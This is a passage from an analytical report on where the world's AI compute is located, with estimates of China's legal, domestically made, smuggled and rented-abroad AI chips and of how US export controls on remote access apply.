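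Epoch AI's own figures differ by a few percentage points. According to an earlier estimate, the United States "held" about 75% of frontier AI compute at the end of 2025, but the explorer implies a lower share. Given how fast chip sales have grown, nearly 40% of all compute delivered since 2022 would have arrived in the first half of 2026. If 78% of that went to the United States and the overall US share is 72%, the US share before 2026 was only about 68%. "Held" could refer to ownership, which would explain the difference, or one of the methods could be off by several points.

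### How a small sample can mislead

A sample that contains 10% of every country's chips gives the right shares. The trouble starts when coverage differs from one country to another, and Pilz and colleagues found large differences between companies. They compared their dataset with public claims about how many chips each company had at the end of 2024:

- **Meta:** 149,000 of 350,000 H100s, or 43%.
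- **Microsoft:** 118,000 of an estimated 475,000 to 855,000 H100s, or 14% to 25%.
- **Google:** 8,000 of 170,000 H100s, or about 5%. Google's own TPUs are a separate gap, with less than 4% of them in the dataset.
- **Apple:** none of 180,000 H100s.
- **ByteDance and Tencent:** 8,000 of the Chinese companies' combined 540,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, all of them ByteDance's.

A company ranking based on the dataset would put Meta ahead of Microsoft and show Apple with no AI supercomputers, so the team did not analyse individual companies. For countries, the gaps at Apple and Google matter less than they seem to, because Meta's good coverage partly offsets them within the American total, though it is unknown whether it does so completely.

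The possible error is large. If the dataset contained 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the true American lead would be 2.4 to one, not the measured 4.8 to one. If the coverage rates were reversed, the lead would be 9.6 to one. All three ratios are compatible with overall coverage of 10% to 20%.

To narrow this range, Pilz and colleagues used a report by the market research firm IDC, which put China's total AI capacity at 7.25 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second in 2024. The Chinese systems in the dataset had 1.46 × 10^20, or 20% of that. The true coverage is probably a little higher, because IDC's total includes some machines too small for the dataset's definition. If the dataset still covered about 20% of China's capacity in March 2025, the case with the small American lead can be ruled out, and the lead was between five and ten to one.

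This check is useful, but it covers only one side of the comparison. The team found no reliable national total for the United States or any other country, so the American figure still depends on the rough estimates for companies and chip types. The paper calls the country shares "likely robust". That seems fair for the order of the countries and the large American lead, but the 75% and 15% could each be off by several percentage points even if every system in the dataset is recorded correctly.

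A single system can also change the national shares. xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, had slightly more 16-bit performance in March 2025 than all the Chinese systems in the dataset together. Without it, the American share would have been about 70% and the Chinese share nearly 19%. If the dataset missed one Chinese site of similar size, China's actual share would have been almost twice the share reported.

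Changes over time are even less reliable. China's share in the dataset rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the peak was real. The dataset covered 12% of the Chinese capacity in IDC's figures in 2021 and 13% in 2022, so there is no sign that they had found unusually many Chinese systems at the time. If the peak is an error, missing American systems are the more likely cause. Coverage of China then doubled from 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2024, which is why Chinese capacity grew 3.5-fold that year in the dataset but only 1.7-fold in IDC's figures.

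*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had mapped more than 60 very large AI data centres by July 2026, only three of them in China. The mapped sites have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed compute. That share implies a world total of about 44 million H100e, but chip sales suggest about 33 million at that date. Some of the sites were still under construction, so the 12 million may include capacity that did not yet exist. Most of the world's AI compute is outside the mapped sites, and China's share of those sites, about 5%, may differ from its share of capacity.

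### China's withdrawal from the Top500 list

Researchers used to have better data on China's large computers. The Top500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993, using results that owners submit voluntarily. Many entries include the total number of accelerator cores in the machine. Pilz and colleagues divided this total by the number of cores per chip to work out how many AI chips a machine had, and confirmed the method on machines with known chip counts.

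Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022. Before then, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers had often led to American sanctions. The US government put the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. After the chip controls of October 2022, owners had reason to keep quiet about their systems, especially if they had smuggled chips.

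Pilz and colleagues found fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022 but more again for 2024, and they conclude that the secrecy did not reduce their coverage. Their comparison with IDC supports them on quantity, but the information about each system is worse. Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, or give a performance figure without saying which number format it refers to. Some add up several campuses in one "computing zone", and others give the number of server racks. The team also withheld its method for finding Chinese systems, because Chinese web pages that earlier reports cited had been redacted or replaced with malware. This protects the sources but makes it harder for other researchers to check the Chinese figures.

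The Top500 would now be a poor guide to AI compute even if China took part. Its benchmark measures 64-bit arithmetic, while AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores on the benchmark, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit. Cloud companies also have little reason to take part, because running the benchmark takes an expensive machine away from paying work. Governments and universities have more reason to, but the public sector's share of performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. China's withdrawal therefore hides mainly its public supercomputers, since the clusters of ByteDance or Tencent would probably have been missing anyway.

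### What customs records can and cannot show

Customs records don't depend on owners disclosing their data centres, because shipments must be declared regardless. But the product codes on those declarations don't match AI hardware well.

The processor code that OEC uses is far too broad, as the first section showed. OEC's server code is also too broad, since it includes ordinary computers with no AI chips. But a good part of the AI hardware must have crossed borders under other codes, because world imports under the server code came to $35 billion in 2023, less than Nvidia alone earned from AI compute in roughly the same year.

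Chips that travel inside finished goods also distort the trade data. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares American chip use with reported imports. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, so it should be importing around 15% of world production. It reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of the world total. Most of the missing chips arrive inside phones, computers and servers. A country that assembles AI servers can therefore appear to be a large buyer of chips, while the trade data show the country that installs the servers importing only "computers".

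The raw codes can give a different ranking from the Chip Imports explorer. A chart on Voronoi, a data graphics site, shows that the United States received 29.7% of Taiwan's exports of integrated circuits and data-processing units in 2025, while China and Hong Kong together received 30.9%. The explorer also depends on shipments from Taiwan, yet it gives the United States seven times as much AI compute as China. The two can both be right because Taiwan also sells China large numbers of chips for phones, cars and appliances, which add no AI compute. The chart does agree with the explorer on the direction of change. China and Hong Kong's share has fallen from an average of 57% in 2017–2022, and the American share, once 4%, has risen.

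A chip may also leave the final destination listed on its customs form. Hong Kong was the largest importer under OEC's processor code in 2023, but much of what arrives there goes on to the mainland. AEI notes that the United Nations treats Hong Kong and China as separate customs territories, so a chip that moves from one to the other counts as an export again.

Stockpiled chips complicate any estimate of China's share. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to bring them into the mainland in bulk. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile would be 1–2% of the world's AI compute. An analyst who counts Hong Kong as part of China would add it to the Chinese total even though none of the chips was running.

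Two countries can record the same trade differently. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on China's records would therefore place over $3 billion more of servers in China than one based on Malaysia's. The discrepancy is consistent with smuggling, but the customs codes do not show how many of the servers contained AI chips.

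To estimate national shares of compute from such records, Epoch AI has to separate AI hardware from other goods under the same codes and trace it through countries where it stops only for assembly or resale. Tracing errors leave the world total unchanged but assign compute to the wrong country. The American figure is probably the most reliable, since the United States is mainly a final destination for AI servers. Figures for trading hubs are much more prone to error.

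### Countries other than the United States and China

If the United States has 72% and China about 10%, all other countries together have about 18%, compared with only about 10% in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. Part of the difference could be real growth since March 2025, as governments in France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have begun to invest in domestic AI computing. The team's searches were also more likely to miss sites announced in languages other than English or Chinese. Figures based on customs data may also count chips toward trading hubs that later re-exported them.

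The European Union had about 5% of the 16-bit performance in the dataset. Its 50,000 H100e were a quarter of Colossus's total, and the other traditional supercomputing powers, Japan and the United Kingdom, had similarly marginal roles. Pilz and colleagues suggest multiplying national totals by five to ten to allow for missing systems, which would give the EU 250,000 to 500,000 H100e. That multiplier is an average for the whole dataset and may be too high for Europe. Governments publish much more about their computers than companies do, so the dataset probably covers a region with many public machines better than one where cloud companies own nearly everything.

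For a smaller country, the error can be as large as the estimate. Missing a cluster of 25,000 H100s, about 2% of the dataset, would hardly change the American share, but it would halve the estimated total for a country with one other cluster of that size. Location, ownership and use are also most likely to diverge in smaller countries, because one foreign cloud company can own most of the local chips and rent them to customers anywhere.

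If each large owner reported how many chips of each model it had running in each country, and how many of those it rented to customers from each other country, anyone could calculate where AI compute is located, who owns it and much of who uses it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure, which would provide something close to the first of these counts. A US rule of this kind could cover American companies' data centres at home and abroad, which hold most of the world's AI compute. It would reveal little about compute in China, where foreign governments would have to rely on intelligence, as Pilz and colleagues also suggest, or on whatever Chinese owners choose to publish.

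## How much AI compute is in China, and how much of it was smuggled?

China had roughly 1.8 to 2 million H100e of AI compute within its borders at the end of 2025, and probably between a quarter and a third of it was smuggled. These are median estimates. The smuggled share could be as low as an eighth or higher than a half, and Chinese chip production is much less well known than Nvidia's sales.

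Most of the numbers in this section come from two studies. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up legal imports, Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers only smuggling, but in more detail.

| Source of the chips | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Chipmakers' accounts |
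| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and analysts' unit counts |
| Smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | Press reports, court cases and a simulation |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 | Press reports, court cases and a simulation |

The first three rows add up to 1.82 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's figure for smuggling brings the total to 2.03 million. ChinaTalk's headline total is higher, at 2.8 million, because it includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies can use in data centres abroad.

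The two studies are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk takes its counts of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips largely from Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's total for legal imports and Chinese-made chips appears to be about 1.2 million H100e, compared with 1.36 million in the table. China's smaller chipmakers could account for the difference.

### Legal imports

Legal imports are the most certain part of the total because the sellers are public companies. After the first export controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed chips for China, so nearly all of their sales can be counted as Chinese imports. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese buyers got about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the US government restricted those chips in October 2023, and then about 1.5 million H20s. AMD's sales add the equivalent of only about 22,000 H100s. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide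 before the controls. China's share of those sales, perhaps 198,000 chips, is a rough guess.

The H20 makes up nearly half of the legal total, and measuring it in H100e understates its usefulness. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but high memory bandwidth, meaning it can read its memory quickly. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is answering users, and ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than an H100 for this. Legal imports therefore make up a modest share of China's capacity to train models but a much larger share of its capacity to run them.

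The same problem affects the smuggled share. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) adjusts the capacity of each type of chip for how well developers can use it. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, but only 6% of the inference capacity.

Legal sales have since nearly stopped. Nvidia said in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The H200 was supposed to reopen that market, but regulators require H200s ordered by Chinese customers to stay in China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. If Beijing admits the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly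 stored in Hong Kong, legal imports would more than double at once.

### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100e. Nine smaller designers make up the rest, led by Alibaba's chip unit with about 70,000. Epoch AI notes that, on paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, lists those available at the end of that year. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at 200,000 to 300,000, and people familiar with the company's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire also tested a deliberately high figure of 800,000, double the highest public estimate at the time. In September 2026, Epoch AI adopted 800,000 as its central estimate.

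If all of these chips were Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best model that year, 200,000 would equal about 150,000 H100e and 800,000 would equal about 610,000. The difference is as large as ChinaTalk's entire estimate of smuggling. ChinaTalk says its domestic figure is probably more accurate than its smuggling figure because company reports support it. That confidence seems too high for Huawei, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total.

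Part of the disagreement is about memory. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis thought Huawei had enough logic for up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but too little HBM to finish most of the chips. Epoch AI counts more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled before the US restricted HBM sales in December 2024, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Logic dies are probably not the main limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that making millions of dies a month would take at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which would have capacity for about 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. McGuire is more sceptical of SMIC and suggests it may have made few or none of the earlier Ascend dies.

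The Taiwanese company TSMC produced nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which McGuire calls illicit. Grunewald and Fist estimate that two to three million dies would yield 750,000 to 1.1 million 910Cs after packaging losses, or about 580,000 to 860,000 H100e. Much of the compute in the "Chinese-made" row may therefore consist of Taiwanese logic and South Korean memory. Smuggling estimates exclude this compute because they count only finished chips. An estimate of how much of China's compute got around the controls should probably include at least part of it, and the share could then be well over half.

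For 2026, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e, by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with a slower, cheaper kind of memory
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

The total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. It is less than 4% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia this year, but almost as much as all Chinese firms together had produced by the end of 2025. If the estimate is right, China will end 2026 with 2.7 to 2.9 million H100e even without new imports, legal or not. The foreign stockpile should run out during the year, so this output may be hard to sustain.

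The table's figures are based on the chips' rated performance. A 910C counts as 0.77 H100e, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire. At that rate, Huawei's 910Cs would provide about 110,000 H100e less than the table shows.

### The data centre at Horinger

Satellite images offer another way to look for Huawei's chips. The company's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks its construction building by building. Analysts count a building as running when it is finished and the images show coloured streaks over its cooling fans, which indicate that the blades are turning. Water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside are further signs that a building is running. The analysts estimate electrical power from the cooling equipment, then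 convert it into a number of chips by assuming that the site uses 910Bs and 910Cs.

The first building was running by June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye (2026) calculate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that two more buildings brought the campus to 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts by August 2026, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Horinger needs about 2,100 watts per H100e, two and a half times as much as the Nvidia GB200s described earlier. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported average for the whole district. If the racks were full, the three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e.

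The national total can't be confirmed from Horinger, which held only about 2% of the compute in the "Chinese-made" row at the end of 2025. Nearly all of Huawei's chips must therefore have been elsewhere. Horinger is one of the country's largest sites, so its small share suggests that China's compute is spread over many places, which makes a count by satellite much harder.

### What the smuggling cases add up to

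Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways, one starting with chips that left legitimate sales channels and the other with sellers inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The first estimate uses 12 cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the capacity:

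- **Supermicro:** US prosecutors accuse employees of this American server maker of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment says most of them went to China, but specifically claims this for only $510 million worth.
- **Megaspeed:** Bloomberg reported that this Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has shown publicly that they are in China.

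The other ten cases total only about 30,000 H100e. Epoch AI says the true total could be lower than 282,000, since some of these chips may never have reached China, or higher, since other schemes may have gone unnoticed. It makes three corrections.

The first adjustment is for the two big cases. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. At the middle of both ranges, the 282,000 falls to about 191,000. The second adjustment is a general discount for false or exaggerated reports. Its median assumption is that reports are 80% accurate, which lowers the total to about 153,000. The third is for cases that nobody has detected, and it changes the total more than the other two. If investigators and journalists find a quarter of the smuggling, the total is four times what they have found.

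| Assumed detection rate | Total implied by all 282,000 H100e | Total implied by 153,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |

The right-hand column is close to the published result of the full simulation, which has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

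Epoch AI gives two different ranges for the rate. The main text gives 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, and a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The model probably uses the footnote's range. Epoch AI uses a lognormal distribution for other inputs, and the median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of the two ends of its interval, which is 24.5% for the footnote's range and 28% for the main text's. This is only an inference, because the width of the published result would fit either range. The difference mainly affects the low end of the estimate, which is a third higher if the maximum rate is 60% instead of 80%.

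The evidence for either range is thin. Epoch AI bases its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than it resembles drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. The analogy is reasonable, but it isn't direct evidence about chips. Grunewald and Fist give a reason to expect a low detection rate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Some investigations are also still secret, so the number of known cases from 2025 will probably keep rising for years.

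A single detection rate may be a poor way to estimate undetected smuggling when two cases dominate the data. Finding half of 10,000 small deals would provide good evidence about the rest, but finding two huge schemes provides little evidence about whether there is a third. Another scheme the size of the Supermicro case would add as many as 141,000 H100e.

### What the sellers in China add up to

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. For that year, Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers. Sales per seller are much less certain. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. The model uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per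 year.

The middle values, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, give roughly 120,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI assumes that sellers of this kind handle 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 145,000.

The result also depends on whether the sellers' volumes vary together. If all sellers have good or bad years at the same time, the median is about 120,000 before the last adjustment. If each varies independently, a few very large sellers raise almost every simulated total, and the median is closer to 200,000. Epoch AI chose a compromise in which sellers share some of the variation.

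The US restricted the H20 in April 2025, which made smuggling more attractive. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China over the next three months, with one seller handling about $400 million of it. Epoch AI's model therefore assumes that a single seller could handle up to about 40,000 chips a year in that period. It also widens the range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists counted them that year. For the two years together, the estimate based on sellers has a median of about 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

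### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI combines the estimates by averaging pairs of simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion cases. This produces the published median of 660,000 H100e and the interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The median is higher than a weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000 that favours the lower figure, which would be below 615,000. Both distributions have long tails of very high values, and averaging spreads these values over more of the results, which pushes the median up.

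Averaging also narrows the interval, raising the lower bound to 290,000, which is higher than the lower bound of either estimate. This is harder to justify because the two estimates' errors are probably not independent, so they would cancel less often. Five cases appear in both estimates, and both depend on what a small group of journalists managed to find. The Financial Times' $1 billion may also include some of the Supermicro servers. A more cautious interval would run from about 200,000 to 2 million.

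The interval also fits poorly with Epoch AI's remark that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000, because Epoch AI's model gives a slightly more than 5% chance that the total does not.

### Three estimates from mostly the same evidence

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate. In it, Grunewald and Fist put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000. They gave a 75% probability to a scenario with only small sellers, 20% to one that also included cloud companies diverting much larger orders, and 5% to both scenarios being wrong.

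| Year | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses the CNAS figure | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The medians are fairly close, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS and models 2025 in a similar way. Epoch AI also takes its range for the number of sellers in 2024, and its usual range for their volumes, from CNAS. All three rely on the same newspaper investigations. Only Epoch AI's list of diversion cases adds a substantially different method, and some of those cases come from the same articles.

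Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about chip types. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, and that the rest were older A100s, which count for about a third as much. ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100e. Using CNAS's mix would lower ChinaTalk's two-year total from 452,000 to about 415,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were from the newer Blackwell generation, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. The Supermicro indictment and Financial Times reporting both support a large share.

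The Supermicro case also showed how much a single discovery can change these models' estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the indictment became public. CNAS probably gave too little weight to large diversions, since two of them account for most of the alleged capacity in the known cases. On the other hand, Grunewald and Fist warn that they may have overestimated smuggling because they concentrated on how it could succeed rather than on how it could fail.

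### Checks from outside the models

Estimates of China's total compute are too uncertain to work out the smuggled share by subtracting legal imports and Chinese-made chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an IDC forecast that China would have 1,037 exaflops of 16-bit computing capacity by the end of 2025, which equals about 1.05 million H100s. That is less than the legal and Chinese-made chips alone, so the subtraction would give a negative number of smuggled chips. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article points to a Chinese official's speech that gives 1,590 exaflops for the same date. If that is also a 16-bit figure, it equals 1.6 million H100s, and the subtraction leaves the equivalent of about 240,000 H100s for smuggled chips. It is unclear whether owners of smuggled chips would have reported them for either total.

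Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and individual-chip listings about 400. Applied to all the listings, these averages give a plausible total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though some listings may be fake and several sellers may have been offering the same stock. In the cases journalists reported, smuggled chips typically cost about 1.3 times the official price and arrived within weeks. The small premium suggests that buyers had little trouble finding them.

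Trade records can reveal shipments that neither journalists nor prosecutors have found. As the previous section described, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese importers have little reason to hide servers with banned chips, since selling them is legal in China. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were AI servers at prices like those in the Supermicro case, they would provide about 180,000 H100e, or a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

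Innocent explanations could account for some or all of the gap between the two countries' figures. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore or Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's statistics as a Malaysian import without appearing in Malaysia's as an export to China. AEI points out that Hong Kong counts as a separate destination. The two countries may also classify the same machine differently, and many of the servers may contain no AI chips.

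TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese trade figures that put Malaysia's imports of AI chips and similar processors at $4.9 billion in 2024 and $6.5 billion in the first four months of 2025. Much of this could have been for Malaysia's own data centres. Even if the whole $3.2 billion went to China illegally, it would be a minority of what Malaysia bought. Malaysian officials have caught at least one suspicious shipment, though it was tiny by comparison. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport.

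C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These records are useful because they don't come from the newspaper investigations behind the other estimates.

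But the quantities are very small. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the 50 shipments would equal about 750 H100e, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. C4ADS is surely right, but its findings don't show whether the real figure is ten or a thousand times larger. Its third finding concerns Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose owners may have ties to China. Such ties would strengthen the suspicion about one of the two largest cases, but they wouldn't show where the missing chips are.

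### What Nvidia says

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* quotes Nvidia's public claim that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Grunewald and Fist note that Nvidia has also said illicit trade would burden its business and that it insists its customers and partners follow the rules.

Nvidia may be better placed than any outsider to estimate how many of its chips are missing. Its staff had counted Megaspeed's chips site by site, and comparing that count with import records revealed that 50,000 were missing. Megaspeed was already a large and conspicuous buyer, so its case doesn't show what is typical. Doing the same count at randomly chosen buyers would provide an estimate of how many chips are missing overall, without using the detection rate for tax evasion as a substitute.

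## How much compute abroad do Chinese developers rent?

Chinese developers may rent around a million H100e outside China, but no published count exists. One estimate is 1.03 million H100e and another is 670,000, compared with roughly 1.8 to 2 million inside China. Most of the rental abroad needed no US licence until November 2026, so there are no licence records to add up.

### What US law allows

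Export controls apply when goods, software or technology change hands or cross a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could therefore log in to one in Malaysia. Companies headquartered in China need a licence for the chips wherever they go, so the company rented access from someone else instead of buying chips for its own Malaysian site.

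The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this freedom with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that take on such customers after receiving their chips also need a licence, and those that already had such customers must get one by February 17, 2027.

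"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official US measure of chip capacity, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so the limit is about 760 H100s. BIS counts linked data centres together, but a customer who rents 500 H100s from each of several unconnected providers would apparently stay below the limit. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt at any size.

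Data centres inside the United States also appear to be outside the rule. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, which leaves BIS few ways to control who uses them remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would change this by letting BIS regulate remote access. The House passed one version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and a revised version in January 2026. The Senate had still not passed the act when the new rule came out, judging by Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. If the act became law, BIS would still have to write rules under it before any rental was banned.

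Older contracts are now in some doubt. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call BIS's account of the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", and Nvidia has warned customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

### What the known deals add up to

The first systematic evidence came from tenders published by Chinese public institutions. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024), a Reuters review of more than 50 tender documents, found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon's cloud, which they accessed through Chinese intermediaries.

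Most of the sums in the tenders are small. Shenzhen University paid about $28,000 for access to A100s and H100s. Even at $1.30 an hour, the lowest rental price mentioned earlier, that would pay for only two or three H100s for a year. In a much larger tender, a research institute in Suzhou sought 500 servers with eight A100s each, or about 1,300 H100e. A Chinese computing centre won the contract, but Reuters couldn't establish whose cloud it used. The tenders show that Chinese institutions sought this access and sometimes got it, but not how much Chinese developers rent overall, because private companies such as ByteDance don't publish tenders when they rent a data centre.

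Reporting from 2025 and 2026 covers larger deals. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan also cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese cloud provider. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company in the smuggling cases, also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Tang. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites may therefore be as relevant to estimates of rented compute as the missing 50,000 are to estimates of smuggling.

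| Renter or provider | Location | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 6,000 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 38,000 |
| Megaspeed's customers | Southeast Asia | Up to 86,000 | Up to 190,000 |

The Megaspeed figure assumes that the chips Nvidia found were of the same types as the missing ones, and some of the chips may serve customers from other countries. The three cases total at most about 235,000 H100e.

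The biggest renters are probably missing from this table. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan, but the size of the clusters they used is unclear. ChinaTalk calls a ByteDance cluster run by Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, the biggest variable in its estimate.

Construction figures give only a loose upper bound on how much compute Chinese developers rent abroad. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under development in Malaysia. That capacity could power 2 to 3.6 million H100e at the wattages given earlier if all of it went to AI chips, but much of it had not been built and not all of it was for Chinese customers. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and server operators expanding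 across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

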